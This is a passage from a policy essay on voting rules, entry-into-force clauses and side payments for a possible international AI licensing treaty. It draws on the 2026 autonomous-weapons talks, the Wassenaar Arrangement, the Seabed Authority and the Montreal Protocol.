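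On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had already circulated a plan for a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed finishing a draft in 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference.

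The conference stalled on its first day, 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed over the rest of the week. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon someone suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. As the night went on, the majority offered a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption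 that it would become a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption.

At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

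These concessions are close to what Buchanan and Tullock would predict. No other state's consent could replace Russia's, so the majority kept reducing its demands until Russia accepted. The majority apparently preferred a weak mandate to none.

Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told one another in the corridors. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive. According to Anews, she called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Russia or the United States could block that recommendation.

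The American role is harder to judge. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia both weakened the text, and The News International also names Israel as an opponent of binding commitments. But the last objections Løvold describes came from Russia. As long as Russia was willing to block the text, the United States did not have to decide whether to block it alone.

If the parties had been able to outvote Russia and the United States, they could have started negotiations that week, but the vote would not have limited either country's weapons. A treaty among the others might still have been useful, even without two of the armies they most wanted to restrain.

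### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Each member decides for itself which exports to license. The group works by consensus, and objections from Russia, which is a member, have slowed its work on new technologies since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The veto had an unusually direct effect in the European Union, because the EU's control list was supposed to follow what its members had agreed internationally. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) says that in January 2024 the European Commission cited reports of Russia blocking controls on emerging technologies, which kept those technologies off the EU list too. To get around this, the Commission proposed that EU governments make matching commitments outside the group's consensus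 decisions, after which it would add the goods to the list.

The governments made the first commitments in May 2025, 16 months after the proposal. The EU then began to control quantum computers and very powerful chips, among other things. A second round, in force since 20 November 2026, covers some less powerful data-centre chips and more of the equipment for making advanced chips. These are among the goods that an international chip licence would have to cover.

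The Wassenaar Arrangement is still working. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the 2026 update also includes decisions the group took in 2025. According to National Law Review, many of the changes from the international regimes relaxed old limits, such as those on industrial lasers and batteries, while the new chip controls came from the EU governments' separate commitments. The Australia Group, a similar body that covers chemical and biological goods and does not include Russia, did agree to tighten its controls on machines that make DNA.

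By late 2026, the members had two sets of controls, one that they all accepted and another that some of them adopted in parallel. Russia could delay common rules but could not force the Netherlands to sell chipmaking machines to anyone. The parallel controls are less complete, because a member that has not adopted them may still sell the same goods. The suppliers of advanced chipmaking equipment could still do much of what they wanted without Russia, unlike the countries that wanted to limit Russian autonomous weapons.

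### Who uses the veto

The main blockers in both cases were major military powers. Russia is far behind in frontier AI, so it would count as a less advanced state under a licensing regime, but it is hardly typical of one. It was protecting its weapons programmes in Geneva, and it was at war throughout the Wassenaar dispute. India and Pakistan, which earlier used consensus to obstruct nuclear treaties, were also protecting weapons programmes. These cases don't show that states such as Zambia or Indonesia would veto a licence for AI models.

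Trade provides better evidence about less advanced states. In February 2025, South Africa and Türkiye were among the WTO members that blocked a request from 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's rules, according to Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*. The agreement would have bound only the members that accepted it, so the objectors had reasons other than avoiding new duties. A licensing agreement that left out unwilling states might meet the same resistance if a consensus body had to approve it.

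Many poorer countries value the veto that consensus gives them. Third World Network reports that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group at the WTO has defended consensus as a protection for the smallest and poorest members. These countries might resist a move to majority voting even if they supported the licensing rules it was meant to pass, because they could be outvoted on later rules.

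## Decision rules without a single-state veto

Replacing consensus with a vote would stop one member of a licensing regime from blocking the rest, but it would not make any state join. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which covers mining on the deep seabed, defines its parties as "States which have consented to be bound by this Agreement". If 190 countries voted to limit training runs and India had not joined the treaty, Indian developers could lawfully ignore the limit. Customary international law can bind states that have not signed a treaty, but it depends on widespread practice, which does not exist for AI licences.

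A state can, however, consent in advance to decisions that it may later dislike. This is a larger concession than accepting a fixed text, because the state does not know what the majority will want in ten years. Many treaties make the concession reversible by letting members leave after a notice period. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, after the majority had kept up a ban on commercial whaling for more than three decades. An important state may likewise leave an AI regime if the majority imposes decisions it finds unacceptable.

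### Supermajorities

If all 193 UN members voted under a two-thirds rule, a decision would need 129 votes to pass. This makes agreement far more likely than a unanimity rule does. If each state independently accepted a proposal with probability 0.75, the chance that all 193 would accept is practically zero, but the chance that at least 129 would is above 99%. The result is less certain when governments vote in blocs, and any bloc of 65 could block a decision.

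A two-thirds rule in a universal body would do little to protect the states that lead in AI. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so developing countries could pass a decision against the votes of the United States, Europe and Japan. The leading states would probably refuse to join on such terms. One vote per state also rewards whoever recruits the most members. In the International Whaling Commission, supporters and opponents of the whaling ban have accused each other of recruiting small countries with no interest in whales to vote with them.

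### A majority in each of two groups

A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups, such as rich and developing states. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Its members can adjust the size and timing of cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers. According to the text published by Japan's industry ministry, METI, members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting and make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt it "as a last resort". The adjustment then binds every member, including those that voted against it.

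In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries because they used the most. The UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced that condition with a requirement for "a majority of the Parties operating under paragraph 1 of Article 5" and a majority of the other parties. Article 5 covers developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person per year. Rich countries therefore cannot tighten the schedule against the wishes of most developing ones, or the other way round.

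A fairly small group of countries can block an adjustment under this rule, though no single country can. About 50 of the Protocol's 198 parties are outside the developing group, so roughly 25 of them could stop a decision that everyone else supported. The European Union's 27 governments could probably block a decision by voting together.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997) records that those agreed in September 1997 entered into force on 4 June 1998. No parliament had to ratify them. The parties have reportedly never had to vote on an adjustment, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts.

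Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Similarly, members of a licensing treaty could change a compute threshold by vote, but a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on publishing model weights, would bind only the states that consented to it.

A double majority removes the single-state veto only if the leading group includes a number of states that are not really leaders. If an AI treaty put only the United States and China in a group of frontier states, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. In a group of ten, a majority would be six, so no single state could block a decision. The drafters would also have to decide where China belongs, since it counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol but has some of the world's strongest AI developers.

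### Weighted votes

At the International Monetary Fund, a member's votes depend mostly on its financial contribution. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. Any state with a share *s* of the votes can block a decision that requires more than 1 − *s* of them.

Another problem with weighting votes by AI computing capacity is that a state could gain votes by building the data centres that the body licenses. Members would also have to agree whether chips that an American company operates in Abu Dhabi count towards the American or the Emirati total. GDP, which Trager and colleagues mention as a possible basis, changes more slowly and is easier to measure, but it would still give the United States and China the largest shares of the vote.

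### Decisions that stand unless members reject them

A treaty can also let a decision take effect unless enough members vote against it. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* included a cut of 50% from 1986 levels that would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Cancelling the cut would have required the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption. Governments with just over a third of consumption could therefore have protected the cut, and opponents could not have stopped it merely by delaying the discussion.

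Trager and colleagues apply a similar reversal to enforcement. Enforcement is normally difficult to organise, but once every member has written the trade restrictions into its own law, states that want to stop enforcing them have to organise to do so.

The World Trade Organization applies an extreme form of this rule to trade disputes. Its members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the losing government cannot veto it. But the members appoint the appeal judges by ordinary consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments for years. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing it. An AI agency that used reverse voting would need to check every earlier step for a similar veto, including the appointment of its experts and the approval of its budget.

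Reverse voting gives most of the power to whoever makes the initial recommendation. If a committee of engineers recommends a licence and the members can rarely get enough votes to overturn it, the engineers are effectively the licensing authority. A government or company that wanted a favourable decision would then try to influence the engineers instead of the members.

### Standards with an opt-out

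The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft safety. Two-thirds of its Council can adopt a standard. It then takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of members (at least 97) register their disapproval.

A state that cannot or does not want to follow an ICAO standard can deviate from it without anyone's permission. It notifies ICAO of how its own practice differs, and ICAO tells the other members. States cannot do this over the high seas, where the common rules of the air apply to everyone.

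Opting out of the aviation standards can restrict where a state's airlines fly, which is probably why the opt-out has not made the standards meaningless. Other countries have to recognise a state's pilot licences and aircraft certificates only if these meet the minimum standards.

An easy opt-out can let the states most opposed to a rule escape it, as happened with whaling. The International Whaling Commission adopted its ban in 1982 by a three-quarters majority, but a member could exempt itself by objecting within a fixed period. Norway, one of the countries that most wanted to go on whaling, objected and still hunts whales commercially. The ban still protected whales from the countries that accepted it.

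For AI, the effect of an opt-out would depend largely on what the standard covered. If Brazil filed a difference from a standard for testing models, other governments could see what Brazilian developers had not tested and refuse to let those models into their markets. If China filed a difference from a cap on training compute, it would have no cap, and the other members would have to decide whether to keep theirs. An opt-out also does not distinguish between a poor country that lacks qualified inspectors and a rich one that dislikes the rule.

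### The International Seabed Authority

The closest existing model for an AI licensing agency is the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may explore and mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not yet licensed commercial mining. The Authority combines several of the rules above, and its experience suggests how they would interact.

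#### Chambers and mining plans

The Authority's Council has 36 members. Four are large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four come from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four are major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Each of these three groups votes as a chamber. Six more seats go to developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries, and 18 are divided among the world's regions. The developing states among these 24 members form a fourth chamber. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one.

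The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members voting can decide most questions of substance, provided the decision is "not opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers". A single state therefore cannot block such a decision, but three states in the same four-member chamber can.

A mining or exploration plan is harder to stop. It goes first to a Legal and Technical Commission, which votes by simple majority. If the commission recommends the plan, the Council has to approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council takes no decision in the time allowed, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically. If the commission recommends against a plan, the Council can still approve it under the ordinary rule.

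Suppose all 36 members vote and 34 of them want to reject a recommended plan. The other two both sit in the four-member investors' chamber, so that chamber has no majority for rejection and the plan is approved. The rule protects mining companies from a hostile majority, which is what the industrial states wanted. In an AI agency, the same rule would let two states with large AI industries protect any model the experts had recommended, including one they had misjudged.

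#### The revision of 1994

These rules replaced others that the industrial states would not accept. Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, after nine years of talks. The U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), which contains the Clinton administration's letters on the treaty, explains that the United States approved of most of the convention but refused to sign because of the chapter on seabed mining. All the other major industrial countries stayed out because of similar objections. The provisions they disliked included compulsory transfers of mining technology, limits on production, and a review clause that would have allowed three-quarters of the members to change the mining rules for everyone, including states that voted against the change.

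The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on these objections in 1990. The talks became urgent in 1993, when it was clear that enough states would soon ratify the convention to bring it into force with the disputed chapter unchanged. The agreement of July 1994 dropped the compulsory transfers, the production limits and the review clause, and introduced the chambers. It also reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy when the convention entered into force, which was the United States. The Enterprise, the Authority's operating arm, was meant to mine on behalf of everyone. Activating it now required a further decision "which the United States and a few of its allies can block", as the State Department put it.

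The General Assembly adopted the revision by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. To save time, states that had already ratified the convention could sign under a simplified procedure and become bound 12 months after adoption unless they objected in writing. Developing countries gave up a good deal, including much of the power their numbers would have given them. They apparently preferred a weaker Authority that included the industrial states to a stronger one without them.

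The change in voting rules persuaded most of the objectors to join, including Germany, Japan, Britain and the other major industrial countries. But the US Senate has never approved the treaty, so the seat reserved for the United States remains empty, even though US objections had done much to shape the new text.

#### Stuck on the mining rules

The International Seabed Authority can approve a mining plan over many objections, but its general rules for commercial mining need consensus in the Council. More than 45 states now want a moratorium, and the Authority's 172 members ended their annual session in summer 2026 without agreeing on the rules, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

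The 1994 agreement provides for such delays. A state whose company intends to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider that company's application under whatever rules and principles exist. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, made this request in 2021. The deadline passed in 2023, and the Council still has not finished the rules.

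#### American applications outside the Authority

The United States has never joined the Authority and is preparing to license mining in the same waters under a 1980 American law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a rule in January 2026 allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. Part of the 65,000 square kilometres it wants to mine overlaps areas where its sister companies in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

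NOAA had not issued the mining permit by November 2026. On 26 May it had certified only a separate application to explore a different area, and The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes Notice of Intent in the Federal Register* (2026) lists several further steps before a licence, including an environmental review. Conservation groups have sued over the exploration certification, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). NOAA is due to decide by mid-December whether to certify the mining application. The Metals Company's chairman hopes to have the permit within a year, according to *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

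The Authority has responded slowly. Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article strongly critical of the United States, reported in July that members would consider asking an international tribunal for an opinion on mining by non-members. But the environmental group WWF, quoted by dpa-AFX, complained that the session's only significant decision apart from the budget was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

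According to Legal 500, American seabed mining permits would undermine the International Seabed Authority's exclusive jurisdiction and arguably break customary law, but no vote in the Authority can withdraw a permit that NOAA has issued. The United States would have a stronger legal position on AI, because its data centres are on its own territory, where it plainly has the right to make the rules, whereas the international seabed belongs to no country.

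### When a treaty takes effect

The test-ban treaty's entry-into-force clause gave each of 44 named states a veto before any voting rule applied. Drafters can avoid naming states by requiring a set number of ratifications, or ratification by states that account for a certain share of some activity.

The Law of the Sea Convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. A clause like this gives no single state a veto, but the treaty may take effect without the states that matter most. That risk was useful in this case because, as the count approached 60, the industrial states could no longer keep the old mining chapter out of force by waiting, and both sides had a reason to settle.

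The 1994 agreement could enter into force only after 40 states had joined, including at least seven early investors in seabed exploration, five of which had to be developed countries. More than ten states qualified as early investors, so no single investor could hold up the agreement. Governments applied it provisionally from 16 November 1994, and United Nations treaty records show that it entered into force on 28 July 1996. If too few investors had ratified by November 1998, provisional application would have ended. States could therefore begin cooperating at once without committing permanently to a regime that the main investors might never join.

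A neutral-looking ratification threshold based on shares can give one state a veto by accident. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, Russia gained a veto, because the remaining industrial countries accounted for only about 47%. Russia ratified in late 2004, after long bargaining with the European Union. The Paris Agreement of 2015 needed ratification by 55 countries responsible for 55% of global emissions. No country accounted for as much as 45%, so none had a veto, and the treaty took effect within a year.

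The arithmetic is the same as for votes at the IMF. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty that required states with 50% of that capacity to join before it took effect could not start without the United States, while one that required 35% could, but might then leave most frontier training unlicensed. When one country dominates an activity, drafters cannot guarantee that a treaty covers most of it without depending on that country.

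Drafters can at least avoid making a treaty's entry into force depend permanently on holdouts. A clause could require ratification by a large share of states at first and then, after three years, let the states that had ratified put the treaty into force among themselves. A holdout could delay such a treaty but could not keep it out of force for thirty years.

### An illustrative rule set for an AI agency

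The following rules are illustrative, and no government or researcher has proposed them. They assume a treaty that licenses training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and has a Council of 30 member states. The ten members with the most AI computing capacity form the computing chamber. The other members elect 20 states, by region, to a general chamber. The number of seats is fixed, so recruiting new members to the treaty would not change the balance between the chambers. The figures in the table assume that everyone entitled to vote does so.

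| Decision | Rule | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training threshold, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP | 20 of 30 votes, including six in the computing chamber and 11 in the general chamber | Five members of the computing chamber, ten of the general chamber, or any 11 |
| Grant a licence that the technical commission has recommended | Takes effect after 60 days unless the Council rejects it | 18 votes to reject, including at least four from each chamber |
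| Find that a state has broken the rules | A panel of independent experts decides; its finding stands unless the Council rejects it | 20 of the 29 members other than the accused |
| Impose a penalty | The accused state's pending licences are frozen at once; anything heavier needs 20 of the other 29 votes and a majority of each chamber | Five members of the computing chamber, ten of the general chamber, or any ten, not counting the accused |

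The rule for thresholds is adapted from the Montreal Protocol. The Council can adjust thresholds as algorithms improve without a new treaty, but only within the range that states accepted when they joined. Lowering a threshold below 10²⁵ would require an amendment, and the old range would still apply to any state that did not ratify it. This should reassure a country that fears gradually tighter restrictions on its own developers.

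Licensing would follow the Seabed Authority's procedure but with a lower bar for rejection, because a dangerous AI model could do more harm than a badly run mine. If the commission missed its deadline or recommended refusal, the developer would get no licence unless the Council voted for one under the threshold rule. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because nobody would have finished checking the model.

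Experts would make most findings, since whether a data centre carried out an undeclared training run is a question of fact. The accused state would have no vote, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would let China and the United States vote even when accused. Panel members would stay in office until someone replaced them, so that a government could not disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO. Heavy penalties would need broad support because member states would have to carry them out.

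#### Against a blocking minority

Suppose an accident persuades most members to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. India, in the computing chamber, votes against, as do Brazil and six others in the general chamber. The proposal still passes with 22 votes, nine in the computing chamber and 13 in the general chamber. Under consensus, any one of the eight objectors could have stopped it.

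If the United States and four allies in the computing chamber vote against instead, the proposal fails even though the vote is 25 to five in favour. The rules make blocking twice as hard for less advanced states as for states with large data centres. That is unequal, but the seabed negotiations suggest that the leading states would want at least this much before joining, and they might well want more. If the United States insisted on a veto of its own, the others would have to choose between accepting it and having a regime without the United States.

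#### Against an abusive majority

Suppose 18 members of the general chamber, angry about American tariffs, try to reject a licence for a safe American model. They have the 18 votes needed in their own chamber but none from the computing chamber, so the licence takes effect. If four of the United States' rivals in the computing chamber joined them, they would succeed. An appeal to the expert panel would then help, provided the Council had to give a safety reason for every rejection.

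Members of the computing chamber can also abuse their votes. Suppose an Indian company is preparing its first frontier training run. The nine members other than India might offer cheap chips to 11 states in the general chamber in return for their votes to lower the threshold. Together they would have 20 votes and the necessary majority in both chambers, so India could not stop them. But the threshold could not fall below 10²⁵ without India's ratification, and the company could still apply for a licence.

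These rules are weakest when the commission wrongly recommends a dangerous model. Seven members of the computing chamber could protect it even if all 23 other Council members wanted to reject it, and the United States might well find six allies in a chamber of states with large data centres. Letting any ten members order one 30-day pause for further tests would reduce this risk, but it would also let opponents delay any licence by a month.

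## Side payments to states that would lose

No voting rule can make a state join a licensing treaty that would leave it worse off. The states that want the treaty may have to offer such a state a side payment, such as money, technology or access. This can overcome the state's objection only if someone is willing to give as much as it asks for.

### What a signature costs

The participation constraint is the condition that a state must be at least as well off inside an agreement as outside it. If a state values membership at *I* and staying out at *O*, a payment *p* persuades it to join only if

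I + p ≥ O

The smallest payment that works is O − I, which is the state's loss from joining.

Suppose a licensing regime is worth 100 to the leading states, and ten other states would each lose 5 by joining. Paying each of the ten 5 would cost the leaders 50 and leave them with a gain of 50. No state would be worse off, so a deal looks easy to reach.

Under unanimity, however, the ten states have little reason to accept 5 each. There is no regime without the tenth signature, so once nine states have agreed to that price, the tenth signature is worth 100 − 45 = 55 to the leaders. The last state can therefore demand almost 55, or eleven times its loss. If the leaders had already paid the first 45 and could not get it back, the last state could demand almost 100. Every state would like to be last, so all ten may delay signing.

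The leaders could resist by promising every state the same terms as the best-paid one. Giving the tenth state 10 would then mean giving all ten states 10, which would use up the whole gain. But the promise would make it harder to help a state whose losses really are larger.

If seven of the ten signatures are enough, the leaders can pay seven states 35 in total and leave three outside. How much the leaders keep then depends on the harm each outsider does them, for example by hosting unlicensed developers. If each does 4 in harm, the leaders keep 100 − 35 − 12 = 53, slightly more than if they had paid everyone. If each does 15, they keep only 100 − 35 − 45 = 20, and would do better to pay the other three as well. A majority rule therefore leaves the leaders better off than paying every state its loss only if outsiders do little harm.

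It still limits what a holdout can demand. Once seven states have joined, an outsider that would do 15 worth of harm can demand up to 15, three times its loss but much less than 55.

The leaders can also reduce the payments needed by penalizing states that stay out. Suppose members refuse to trade some product with outsiders, which costs each outsider 3. A state that loses 5 by joining now needs only 2 to join, so paying all ten costs 20 instead of 50. This works only if the members would go ahead without the state. Under unanimity, a refusal means no regime and no trade ban, so the state still needs at least 5.

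### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, combined payments with a trade ban. Rich countries used most of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer, but China and India had begun to make refrigerators for their enormous populations. Neither country joined at first, and if both had built large CFC industries, they could have undone much of what the rich countries achieved.

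#### More time

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their CFC cuts by ten years, as long as their consumption per person stayed below a set limit (UNEP, *Article 5*). China and India were far below the limit, so they could use more CFCs before they had to use less.

Later schedules kept the delay and varied it by country. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of refrigerants, most developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A second group has until 2028 to freeze consumption and until 2047 to finish its cuts, and countries with very hot climates may qualify for an exemption.

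Delays can encourage the activity a treaty is meant to limit if a country's allowance depends on what it does in the meantime. Governments agreed on the HFC schedule in 2016 but based the allowances of most developing countries partly on their average use in 2020 to 2022, so a country that used more in those years got a larger allowance. An AI treaty that based each state's allowance on its computing capacity in 2030 would encourage states to build as much as possible before then.

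#### Money

A grace period delays costs but doesn't cover them, so governments meeting in London in June 1990 added a fund. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed a three-year interim arrangement starting in January 1991, with contributions on top of existing aid. The initial budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The United States had opposed new money for this purpose until shortly before the meeting.

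The Multilateral Fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", according to UNEP's *Article 10*. These are the extra costs of complying. If a factory would have spent $2 million on equipment that uses CFCs but spends $3 million on CFC-free equipment, the incremental cost is $1 million. Rich members contribute in proportion to their UN dues, and a committee with balanced membership from rich and developing countries oversees spending. The fund also pays for studies of each country's needs, but not for anything another fund already covers.

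The interim arrangement has lasted 35 years. In 2023 governments agreed to put just under $1 billion into the fund over three years, the largest amount until then, IISD reports. For 2027 to 2029, an expert panel's estimates start at $1.2 billion, according to UNEP. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that governments planned to negotiate the amount in November. States that agree to pay for other states' compliance with an AI treaty should probably expect to keep paying, especially if the treaty's rules keep getting stricter.

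#### The trade ban

The original wording of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, it also barred developing members from exporting them to non-members. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was making the required cuts.

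China joined the treaty in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987 and had not brought in either country, so the fund probably made a difference. But the ban on products was also approaching, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. The negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

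#### Barrett's explanation

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the payments and the threat worked because they were combined. With payments alone, a developing country could have held out for a share of the rich countries' large gains from protecting the ozone layer. The trade ban weakened its bargaining position, because the treaty was already working and staying out would become more costly as more trading partners joined. Developing countries therefore settled for payments that covered their incremental costs.

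The threat of a trade ban would also have been weaker without the fund. China and India had large domestic markets and could have traded with other countries that stayed out. A ban against poor countries that had done little to cause the problem would have seemed unfair, and members might have been reluctant to enforce it. Once the fund covered the cost of complying, it was much harder for a country to claim it could not afford to join.

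An AI regime could copy this combination, but compensation would be harder to calculate. An auditor can compare the prices of two kinds of refrigerator equipment. The direct costs of an AI licence, such as inspectors and better data-centre security, are similarly easy to count. But nobody can say with much confidence what Indonesia would lose by never developing a frontier industry, and its government would have a strong incentive to give a high estimate.

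The other difference is that CFCs had substitutes, so a country could give them up and keep making refrigerators. A state that gives up training large models may have no substitute except someone else's model. Access to that model would then be the most natural compensation.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers benefits in return for restraint. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Unlike the ozone treaty, it does not specify how much anyone must provide. The IAEA helps members use nuclear technology in areas such as medicine and farming, but voluntary contributions fund much of this help.

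It is hard to tell how many states this promise persuaded. Some joined because they had an ally with nuclear weapons, some because they had never wanted the bomb, and some because they wanted their neighbours to give it up. O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, notes that some people in developing countries think the IAEA's programmes have delivered less than the nuclear powers led them to expect.

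Treaty membership also became less valuable in 2008, when the group of countries that export nuclear technology made an exception to let India buy civilian reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The exporters had strategic and commercial reasons, but a government that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same access could fairly question what it had gained.

#### Different prices for different states

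Some states lose more than others by joining a treaty, and each knows its own losses better than others do. Suppose five of the ten states in the earlier example lose 2 each and the other five lose 8 each. The total loss is still 50, but if the leaders cannot tell which states are which, the first five will also claim to lose 8. Paying every state enough to join would then cost 80. Offering each state 2 would cost only 10, but only the first five would join.

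The political scientist Daniel Verdier, in a 2008 article on the nuclear regime, explains why powerful states might combine several approaches. They can offer a general treaty on terms that suit most countries, make separate deals with those that need more persuasion, and leave out those that would demand too much to join. Separate deals take effort, but they let powerful states avoid giving every member as much as the most demanding one requires.

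When Ukraine became independent, it had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and a general offer of nuclear technology would not have been enough to persuade it to give them up. It agreed to do so in a separate deal and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, after Russia promised fuel for its power stations and the United States promised aid. Both countries and Britain also gave assurances about Ukraine's security and borders.

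In AI, a general offer might include access to models and help setting up a regulator, while the United Arab Emirates might negotiate separately over chips and India over computing power. A few such deals would be manageable, but if every government knew that India had got a better offer by complaining, many would complain too.

### Vaccines in return for viruses

Poorer states can obtain payment when they have something that richer ones need, as negotiations over pandemics have shown. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 arrangement in which companies that use the WHO's flu network contribute money and promise to provide a share of their products during a pandemic.

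The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 would extend this bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the detailed terms to an annex, which they planned to finish by May 2026.

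Whether a treaty settles payments before or after it takes effect could matter a great deal. Countries cannot sign the pandemic agreement until the WHO's members have adopted the annex, so a dispute over payment holds up the whole treaty. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, before its fund existed, and China and India then had to decide whether to join a treaty already in force. An AI treaty that left payments to a later annex would be at less risk of such a delay if the rest of it could take effect first, though poorer states might refuse to sign before they knew what they would receive.

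Most less advanced states have nothing in AI as useful as a virus sample. The nearest equivalents may be quick reports of accidents and permission to inspect data centres. Other countries would benefit from both, so they would have a reason to pay for them.

### What an AI regime could offer

Several proposals for AI include side payments, usually called "benefit-sharing". *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members. Sharing is meant to compensate states for accepting the other two commitments. The countries that gain most from AI would contribute, and the recipients would help design the programme and choose what they wanted from it. The international agency Belfield proposes would similarly promote research and access as well as check compliance.

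*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money these systems earn. The table below compares the main offers, including two that don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

| Offer | Who would probably value it most | Can the provider take it back? |
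|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rich importers and large developing economies | Not after delivery |
| Cloud computing | Universities and companies without their own data centres | Yes |
| Use of a hosted model | States with good internet access but little money | Yes |
| A share of AI revenue | Poor states | Only future payments |
| A seat in a joint project | Mid-sized economies with engineers and computers | Partly, since members keep what they learn |
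| Testing of models | Small states without a testing institute | Future tests only |

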